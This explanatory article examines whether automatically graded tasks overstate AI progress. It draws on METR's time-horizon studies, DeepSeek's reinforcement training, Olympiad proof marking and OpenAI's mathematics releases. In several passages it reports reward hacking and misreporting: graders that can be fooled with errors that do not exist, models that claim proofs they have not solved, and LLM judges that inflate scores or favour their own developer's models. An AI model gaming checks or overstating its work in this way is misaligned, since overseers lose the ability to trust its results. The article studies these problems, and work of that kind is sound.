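| Knowledge and realism | A need to seek out information; an unusual constraint; a real-life source, without simplification |
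| Changes to the worker | A need to modify itself or its tools; a need to improve its own general performance |

Effects are hard to trace when, for example, a model has to speed up a network of computers that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons. If the network slows down after the model makes a change, it is hard to determine whether the change was the cause. A request to train a good small language model has an unstated requirement that it run at a usable speed, since one that reached the target loss but took a minute to produce each token would be useless.

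The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, METR predicted each task's success rate from its length, subtracted the prediction from the observed rate, and compared the difference with the task's messiness score. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from length, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the difference (R² = 0.25). With the typical β of 0.6, the formula predicts an 8-point drop, from 50% to 42%, when a task takes people about 45% longer.

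This estimate can't be extended to a research paper, because there are no data above a score of 8. A research paper scores 6 to 12 points higher than the average task, so extending the straight line would predict a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower. The estimate may be too large even for METR's own tasks, because the researchers chose properties they expected to be difficult for models of the time. They warn that it may work less well for much older or newer models.

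In one family of tasks, "symbolic regression", a model has to work out a hidden mathematical function, but each probe of the function is costly. Kwa and colleagues listed these among the hardest tasks for their length. METR reported in a March 2026 note that Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one version, while its successor, Opus 4.6, solved it in 83% of attempts.

Mess also slows people down, so it does not necessarily make a task harder for models *relative to people*. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a task where the goal was to find a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name given in the question. That name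 differed slightly from the one in the files, so o1 found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

### Progress on messy and tidy tasks

Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low figure partly reflects their length. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the messier and the tidier ones. The best models must therefore have succeeded on at least 40% of the messier short tasks by May 2025.

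A constant gap between two rising success rates amounts to a delay. If success rises 40 percentage points in 28 months, one additional point of messiness, which lowers success by 8 percentage points, would set models back by a little under six months. Horizons may even have grown slightly faster on the messier tasks, because equal gains in percentage points can mean faster growth where success started lower. With a β of 0.6, a rise from 10% to 50% requires the horizon to double 3.7 times, while a rise from 40% to 80% requires 3.0 doublings.

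However, a program scored both the messy and the tidy tasks. The parallel trend is evidence that mess does not slow progress on gradable tasks, but it does not show how fast models improve on work that no program can score. As Thomas Kwa notes in a later piece for METR, developers can also train models on any task that can be graded automatically, whether messy or tidy.

The ratings also miss some of the mess that matters most for the grading gap, because METR counted unstated requirements only if the scoring checked for them. If a scoring program ignored the speed of the small language model, the task would not count as messy on this property, and the uselessly slow model would pass. AI models that got better at passing checks, but no better at meeting the purpose behind them, could raise the success rate on both sets of tasks at once.

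### Issues from METR's own code

One experiment did include work that nobody had selected for gradability. Kwa and colleagues gave three models five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories. The maintainers reviewed the results by hand, scoring each from 0 to 1. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, which makes six tasks:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
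|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first job | 235 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Whether o1 did better or worse than expected on the four tasks that both groups attempted depends on whose times are used as task lengths, because the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR put o1's horizon at 39 minutes. With that horizon and a β of 0.6, the logistic formula predicts an average success rate of 80% using the maintainers' times and 33% using the contractors'. The model's actual average score was 43%, which is 37 points below the first prediction and 10 points above the second. These scores include partial credit, and four tasks are far too few to estimate a selection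 gap.

Contractors often did not know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. Adding simple comments to ten files (issue 11) took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in every attempt. The maintainers' times are more suitable for judging whether a model could replace the project's own staff, and the contractors' times for comparing a model with a freelancer. METR recommends interpreting a two-hour task in its published horizons as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

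The experiment also shows that holistic review can be fairly consistent if the reviewers know the project. Maintainers' scores had correlations of 88–91% with one another, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per submission, and contractors took 8.

### Horizons in other domains

Some tasks that programs can score are still hard for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks gave similar figures.

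Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. In OSWorld, one such benchmark, models operate ordinary desktop programs, and scripts check the results. *Where's my ten minute AGI* notes that people complete about 73% of these tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of 2025 completed a little over 40%. The horizons were growing about as fast as in the other domains, so computer use lagged by about two years.

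Poor mouse control explains part of this. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read web pages as text, so clicking may not be the whole explanation. An evaluator who compared software tasks with screen-based office work and assumed that gradability explained the entire difference would be badly wrong.

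The 40- to 100-fold figure is rough because many of the human times are estimates, and METR assumed a β of 0.6 for benchmarks that published only overall scores. In some domains a time horizon is not meaningful, because length does not predict difficulty. In tests of video understanding, for example, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

The data for all but one of the domains came from benchmarks. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same domain, because benchmark tasks can be scored with little effort, which makes them easy to train on. METR does not know how large the difference is, or whether it affects the rate of progress as well as the level of performance. The exception was Tesla's self-driving software, which was measured on the road. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than in the other domains, but one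 company's driving system is weak evidence about how language models do at office work.

### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

Witkin argues more broadly that the errors in the METR graph compound until nothing useful remains. Besides criticizing the human times, he suspects that models saw some of the answers in training. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks in METR's selection and found 11 with public solutions and 10 more with only the tasks public.

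METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but in its March 2026 note it recalculated the horizons using only tasks whose instructions and solutions it had kept private. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, and some rose. This suggests that memorised answers had little effect overall, although METR counted fewer tasks as public than Witkin did and may have missed some that worry him. Opus 4.6's horizon, however, fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, where the aim is to improve a number. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's horizon.

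Witkin is right that METR's published error bars leave out uncertainty about human times. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous author who used AI to write nearly all the code, added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Systematic error matters more. If the people METR timed were all unusually slow or all unusually fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

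The analysis could not test for errors that grow with task length, which are Witkin's main concern about the trend. As a rough calculation of their possible effect, suppose that specialists would be ten times as fast as METR's contractors on tasks near o3's horizon of 110 minutes, but no faster on the two-second tasks near GPT-2's. The rise from two seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings, and correcting for this would remove 3.3 of them. Progress would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 290 days instead of 207.

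Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the scale. They analysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Many of the horizons that METR calculated from maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches fall in this range. If SWE-bench tasks behave in the same way, a sixfold difference such as 50 minutes against 8 may correspond to a fairly small difference in ability.

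In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa responds to general criticism of METR's time-horizon graph. He concedes that the tasks are cleaner and better defined than real work, and that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. The published horizon for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months for software and research tasks. Human times on these tasks span a factor of about 10,000, so he thinks even errors related to task length would not change the slope much. He reports a colleague's warning that most of the longest tasks have estimated human times instead of measured ones, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

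In the comments published by Transformer, a reader objected that the graph must contain some signal. Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero", though he accepted that the graph is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering. He also dismissed similar trends in other domains, arguing that those benchmarks share the same flaws and that developers train for all of them. The reanalyses make his position on the software trend hard to defend, but they don't address his objection about realism because they all use automatically scored tasks.

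### METR's measurements in 2026

The original suite had too few long tasks for later models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days.

The best models soon reached the limits of the new suite as well. Understanding AI reports that METR gave Opus 4.6 a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

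*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's next set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to ordinary research work than scored coding tasks are, but the results do not isolate the effect of gradability, because designing an evaluation takes different skills from writing code.

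Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring selects for clearly defined tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The internal horizons could be shorter partly because they compare models with a company's own staff instead of outside contractors. That would not explain the slower growth unless the kind of work staff gave the models also changed over those months.

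## Mathematics: final answers and written proofs

The effect of RLVR is hard to isolate in software, where gradable tasks also tend to be clearly described and easy for an agent to check as it works. Mathematics allows a better comparison because a question that asks for a number can be as precise as one that asks for a proof, and a model working without tools gets no outside feedback on either. But a program can instantly compare a number with a stored answer, whereas until recently only a trained person could judge a written proof. If models did much better on answers than on proofs, and the gap closed once developers found a way to train on proofs, that would suggest that training caused the gap.

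### How a model learns from an automatic check

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described its version of RLVR in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

At each training step, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program gives every attempt a reward. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer, which the model has to put in a box, with the correct one. In programming, it runs test cases. A separate reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. The training program then compares each reward, *r*, with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

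advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the adjustments small, it caps the credit for changing an attempt's probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and two pass (reward 1) while six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rarer successes count for more. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which uses the same method, leaves attempts with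 zero advantage out of its updates. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so it learns mainly from questions it already solves occasionally.

Guo and colleagues deliberately put no constraints on the reasoning, so in mathematics the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. In the example, a lucky guess and a flawless derivation both get +1.73. A derivation with one slip in the last line gets −0.58, and so does an admission that the model could not solve the problem. Since only an answer has a chance of passing, this kind of training encourages a model always to give one.

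R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. A person marking one attempt a minute would have needed more than 40 years of full-time work to mark them all. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1, a version with further training that made its answers more readable and more useful in conversation, scored 79.8%.

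### Verifier's law and what it means for evaluators

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a general rule out of results like these. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he observes that some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check, such as an essay full of factual claims. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five conditions, which apply differently to the two kinds of mathematics:

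| Condition | What it requires | Contest answer | Proof marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Largely |
| Fast | A check takes a few seconds | Yes | No |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Yes | No |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks quality | Mostly, but bad reasoning can reach the right number | Yes, with skilled markers |
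| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked | No, only right or wrong | Yes, with partial marks |

Wei considers the last condition the easiest to work around, because averaging right-or-wrong verdicts over many examples gives a graded score. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can also make a task easier to verify.

His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But, as he says, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any tasks that are hard to verify, so their history cannot show that AI would have made slower progress on such tasks. The law also has no scale for verifiability, so "proportional" cannot be literal.

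Developers can train on anything that a program can grade. Thomas Kwa therefore concluded in a January 2026 note for METR that evaluators who want gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the laboratories do, which he thinks is hard.

Kwa's argument doesn't require anyone to have trained on the benchmark itself, but it does assume that practice in the laboratories' environments helps more with a new gradable task than with ordinary work. If the skill carried over equally well to both, RLVR would raise benchmark scores and real performance together. The size of the overestimate can't be inferred from the argument, and could be anything from trivial to very large.

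### Separating practice from other causes

In an ideal experiment, a laboratory would train copies of one model on different kinds of task for the same number of steps, and people would then review each copy's work on every kind. If practice is the cause, each copy should do best on the kind it practised, and gradable tasks left out of training should show little advantage. If clear specification is the cause, gradable tasks should be easier for every copy, because a task is equally clear whatever the model has practised.

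Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 at several stages of its training, though they did not run this experiment. The first pair of scores below comes from before and after a stage of RLVR on reasoning tasks, and the second from before and after a final stage that also rewarded general helpfulness.

| Benchmark | How it is scored | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Before final stage | After final stage |
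|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Final answer | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | Test cases | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | LLM judge | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult general requests) | LLM judge | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The RLVR stage raised the AIME score by 15 points but changed scores on the two benchmarks of general requests by only +6 and −4. The pattern reversed in the final stage. Scores mostly followed what the model was being trained on at the time, as the training explanation predicts.

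SWE-bench Verified could be a more telling case, because a program can grade it but DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Guo and colleagues say the tests take too long to run, and give this as the reason R1 was not a huge improvement on its predecessor there. That also fits verifier's law, since the tasks are slow to grade. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 5 points during the RLVR stage, almost as much as the 6-point rise on LiveCodeBench, which resembles the contest programming the model did practise. The table shows a much clearer difference between mathematics and conversation than between programming the model practised and programming it hardly practised.

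### Full proofs in the spring of 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a written proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release, so the first models tested could not have seen the answers in training. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, with instructions to include every step. Four judges, all former members of national Olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for one, marked the 264 solutions. Two judges marked each problem independently, using a scheme that gave partial credit. The solutions were anonymous, though less fully for five models added later.

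DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or about 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models got full marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 released at the end of May scored 12.6. The update came out after the problems were public, so its training data may have included them.

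Some of the fall from 80% to 5% must be due to difficulty, because the USAMO is a harder contest than the AIME, which students take to qualify for it. The seven weakest models also scored poorly on the two easiest USAMO problems, averaging about 1.0 and 0.2 points out of seven, but even an easy USAMO problem is harder than most of the AIME. The fall therefore does not measure the grading gap, which would require judges to mark the reasoning behind the same AIME answers that the program had accepted.

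The models' mistakes are better evidence that training played a part. Many models put a final answer in a box even though most of the problems asked only for a proof. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then mistakenly boxed only the number 2. Models also tended to find a pattern in a few small cases and assert that it always held, which often gives the right number but doesn't prove it. And while human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, the models almost always claimed that they had. All three habits would score well under a reward based only on the final answer.

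Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace the human judges with LLM judges. They gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct marking:

| Who wrote the solutions | Human judges | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
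| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

On average, two of the model judges gave about four times as many points as the human judges, and o3-mini put QwQ in first place. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the human scores but favoured solutions by OpenAI's own models. A detailed rubric and a correct solution were evidently not enough to make an ordinary model a reliable marker. Training with one of these judges as the reward would have taught models to write proofs that look convincing, whether or not they are correct.

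### Training a model to mark proofs

The results changed within four months. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools. OpenAI arranged the test itself, and three former medallists marked the proofs independently.

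A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had thought this was out of reach, partly because training would need so much grading: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI said that it had not trained the model specifically on Olympiad problems, and credited general advances in reinforcement learning. The result shows that models could overcome the weakness quickly, but it doesn't show what made the difference, because OpenAI did not disclose the method.

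That November, DeepSeek published a method for training a model to grade proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a language model, which they call the verifier, to critique each proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier received a larger reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's score.

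The verifier can earn that reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing an error that does not exist. Experts therefore rated the critiques as well, and Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the cited errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing errors lowered the reward. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

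The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its main reward. The model also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the model's mark for its own proof agrees with the verifier's and its criticisms are sound. A perfect proof with a correct self-assessment gets 1, and a fatally flawed proof that the model claims is perfect gets 0. If the model accurately describes the flaw instead, it gets 0.24, whereas admitting failure earned nothing under final-answer rewards.

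As the proofs improved, people took longer to find the remaining mistakes. Shao and colleagues had the verifier criticise each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier confirm or dismiss the alleged errors. A proof with enough confirmed criticisms got the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with no confirmed criticisms got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

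For the hardest contests, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four of six, with partial credit on a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human.

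All of these problems were already public, and DeepSeek arranged the marking. The human marks are still much more informative than the model's own 64 checks, because the checks may all miss the same errors. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching an error, that error would pass all 64 about 4% of the time, but an error that the verifier could not recognise would always pass.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is not a clean test of the training explanation either, because it used a newer base model than DeepSeek-R1 and much more computation per problem than the USAMO study allowed. Still, Petrov and colleagues had suspected that group-relative training might be insufficient for tasks that demand logical precision. Shao and colleagues used the same kind of training with a different reward, which suggests that the problem had been the reward rather than the learning method.

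### Research proofs in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, and markers know roughly what to look for. New research is harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that specialists had set for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company thought that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but it no longer believed one that it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

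On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains that they form 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of the same result. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure is best read as a minimum for the share with faults, because mathematicians had had little time to read the rest.

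The release also does not give a success rate, so the manuscripts show that the model can sometimes do research mathematics, but not how often. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results that it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9%, but some families may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct results that it found uninteresting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

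About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This automatic check gives very few false passes when the question is whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Its main weakness as a test of models used to be that, as Petrov and colleagues point out, a small slip can make it reject an otherwise valid proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries about the larger part that has no Lean version, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

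Lean cannot show that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, or that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the written proof. A reader learning the argument from the paper would therefore be studying a proof that Lean had not checked. Hansen thinks the code probably describes a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

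Human reviewers also consider whether a result is new and whether the manuscript credits earlier work and is easy to understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae. Another mathematician could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. There is no count of how many of the manuscripts a good journal would accept, so nobody can calculate a grading gap for the ones that passed Lean.

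OpenAI's latest claim, made on 26 October, is that its model proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The public cannot review the 1,147-page proof because the company is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct.

### Work without a settled standard

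On one reading, the gap between answers and proofs came from what developers had trained models on. Within a few months, models went from scoring about 5% on one Olympiad to winning a gold medal at another, and DeepSeek got a similar result by changing the reward. If so, a poor result today on work that can't yet be graded automatically is weak evidence of how models will do next year, because somebody may build a grader for it in the meantime.

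On a less optimistic reading, proofs were always a favourable case for automatic grading. Human marking of proofs clearly failed only two of Wei's five conditions, speed and scale, and a trained grader can supply both. Mathematicians already agreed on what makes a proof valid, so experts could provide consistent scores to train the grader on. The meta-verifier worked because an alleged error in a proof either exists or doesn't. If a critic complains that an essay is dull or a business plan too cautious, there may be no fact for a second grader to confirm.

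The two readings are compatible. The mathematical evidence makes the first a fairly convincing explanation of the 2025 gap, but gives little reason to expect equally fast progress where competent people disagree about quality. The October manuscripts fit both. Their exposition is more uneven than their logic, either because clear writing is harder to grade or because OpenAI put less effort into training for it.

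DeepSeek's training of R1 on general requests is a more direct test. Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference, made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall, and trained a reward model to predict the preferences. The final stage of R1's training used this reward model and a safety reward model in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Over the whole stage, the model's score rose by 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard.

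Training against an LLM judge can quickly produce large gains on tasks with no fixed answer, at least according to other LLM judges. It is less clear whether people would have seen a comparable improvement. DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the model was trained against something close to that benchmark's marking scheme. Both benchmarks use an LLM judge, and the gain could partly come from learning what such judges score highly.

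Guo and colleagues stopped at 400 steps because longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task well. For the same reason, they avoided learned graders for mathematics and programming. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. Ten months later, DeepSeek was using a learned grader as the main reward for proofs, with a meta-verifier to check it and repeated retraining to keep it ahead of the model. Whether similar safeguards would work for writing depends on how much of its quality a second grader can confirm. Other developers are trying to apply the same methods to writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025), for instance, adapts group-relative training to it.

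A rubric partly helps by breaking a vague judgement into narrower questions that graders can answer more consistently, such as whether a memo names the main risk and gives a cost. But a memo can satisfy every item and still be useless to the person who asked for it, just as code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. The USAMO judges also had a rubric, but when a valid solution did not match it, they relied on their shared understanding of proof to award the points anyway. Reviewers of a memo may have no such shared standard.

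In METR's measurements from November 2026, models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. This suggests that training with rubrics and LLM judges had not closed the gap by then, but the measurements do not show how much effort developers had put into such training. A more informative test would have people compare a model's work from before and after training with an LLM judge, without knowing which is which, and then check whether their preferences match the judge's scores.

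## Large software projects that a model can check for itself

Unlike a model that writes a proof without tools, a coding agent can usually test its work as it goes and undo its mistakes, so one error need not end the attempt. This self-checking helps the model during a task, whereas RLVR improves it before the task starts. Self-checking should help most on long projects, where there are the most chances to go wrong.

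### Checking after every step

Take an invented project of 100 steps. The model gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability 0.98^100, which is 13%. Now suppose that the model can test its work after each step and redo any step that fails. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right on one try and *d* the share of mistakes that the tests catch. The chance that a step ends up right is then

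*p* / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

If the tests catch 90% of mistakes, the success rate per step is 0.98/0.982, or 99.8%, and the success rate on the whole project rises to 82%. This takes only about two extra tries per hundred steps.

| Steps in the project | Success without tests | Tests catch 90% of mistakes | Tests catch 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 50% | 93% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 90% |
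| 340 | 0.1% | 50% | 71% |
| 680 | 0.0001% | 25% | 50% |

The project length at which the model succeeds half the time rises from 34 steps to 340 with the weaker tests and 680 with the better ones. Halving the share of mistakes the tests miss roughly doubles this length.

Checking only at the end is much less useful. A model that could test only the finished product would need an average of seven or eight complete attempts to get the 100-step project right, and nearly a thousand for the 340-step one.

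The calculation assumes that the model can undo its mistakes and that it will eventually get each step right. If the model is unable to do one of the steps, more tries will not help. Mistakes that no test covers also accumulate, however long the model keeps working.

### Rebuilding programs without the source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, built with METR and released in June 2026, is a benchmark of long projects with very good feedback. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs all take typed commands and return text. They range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages, and include tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

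The model gets the program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, so it can try any command and see the correct response. It also gets example tests and a tool that scores its code on them without ending the attempt. It has no internet access. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that a model cannot pass by storing a table of expected outputs. A solution counts as complete only if it produces exactly the same text as the original on every test, visible or hidden. Scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so the new code cannot call it.

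These are close to ideal conditions for self-checking. The model has access to about two-thirds of the tests, and it can create more by running both programs on the same input. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the specification is precise enough for models to track their progress. This lets them keep working for many times the length of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

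MirrorCode's budgets are also unusually large. Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. For most of the programs in MirrorCode, each attempt could use up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with no time limit. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the main results. Models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run, and another four with more than 99% of tests passing. The hardest target was ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. Models also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

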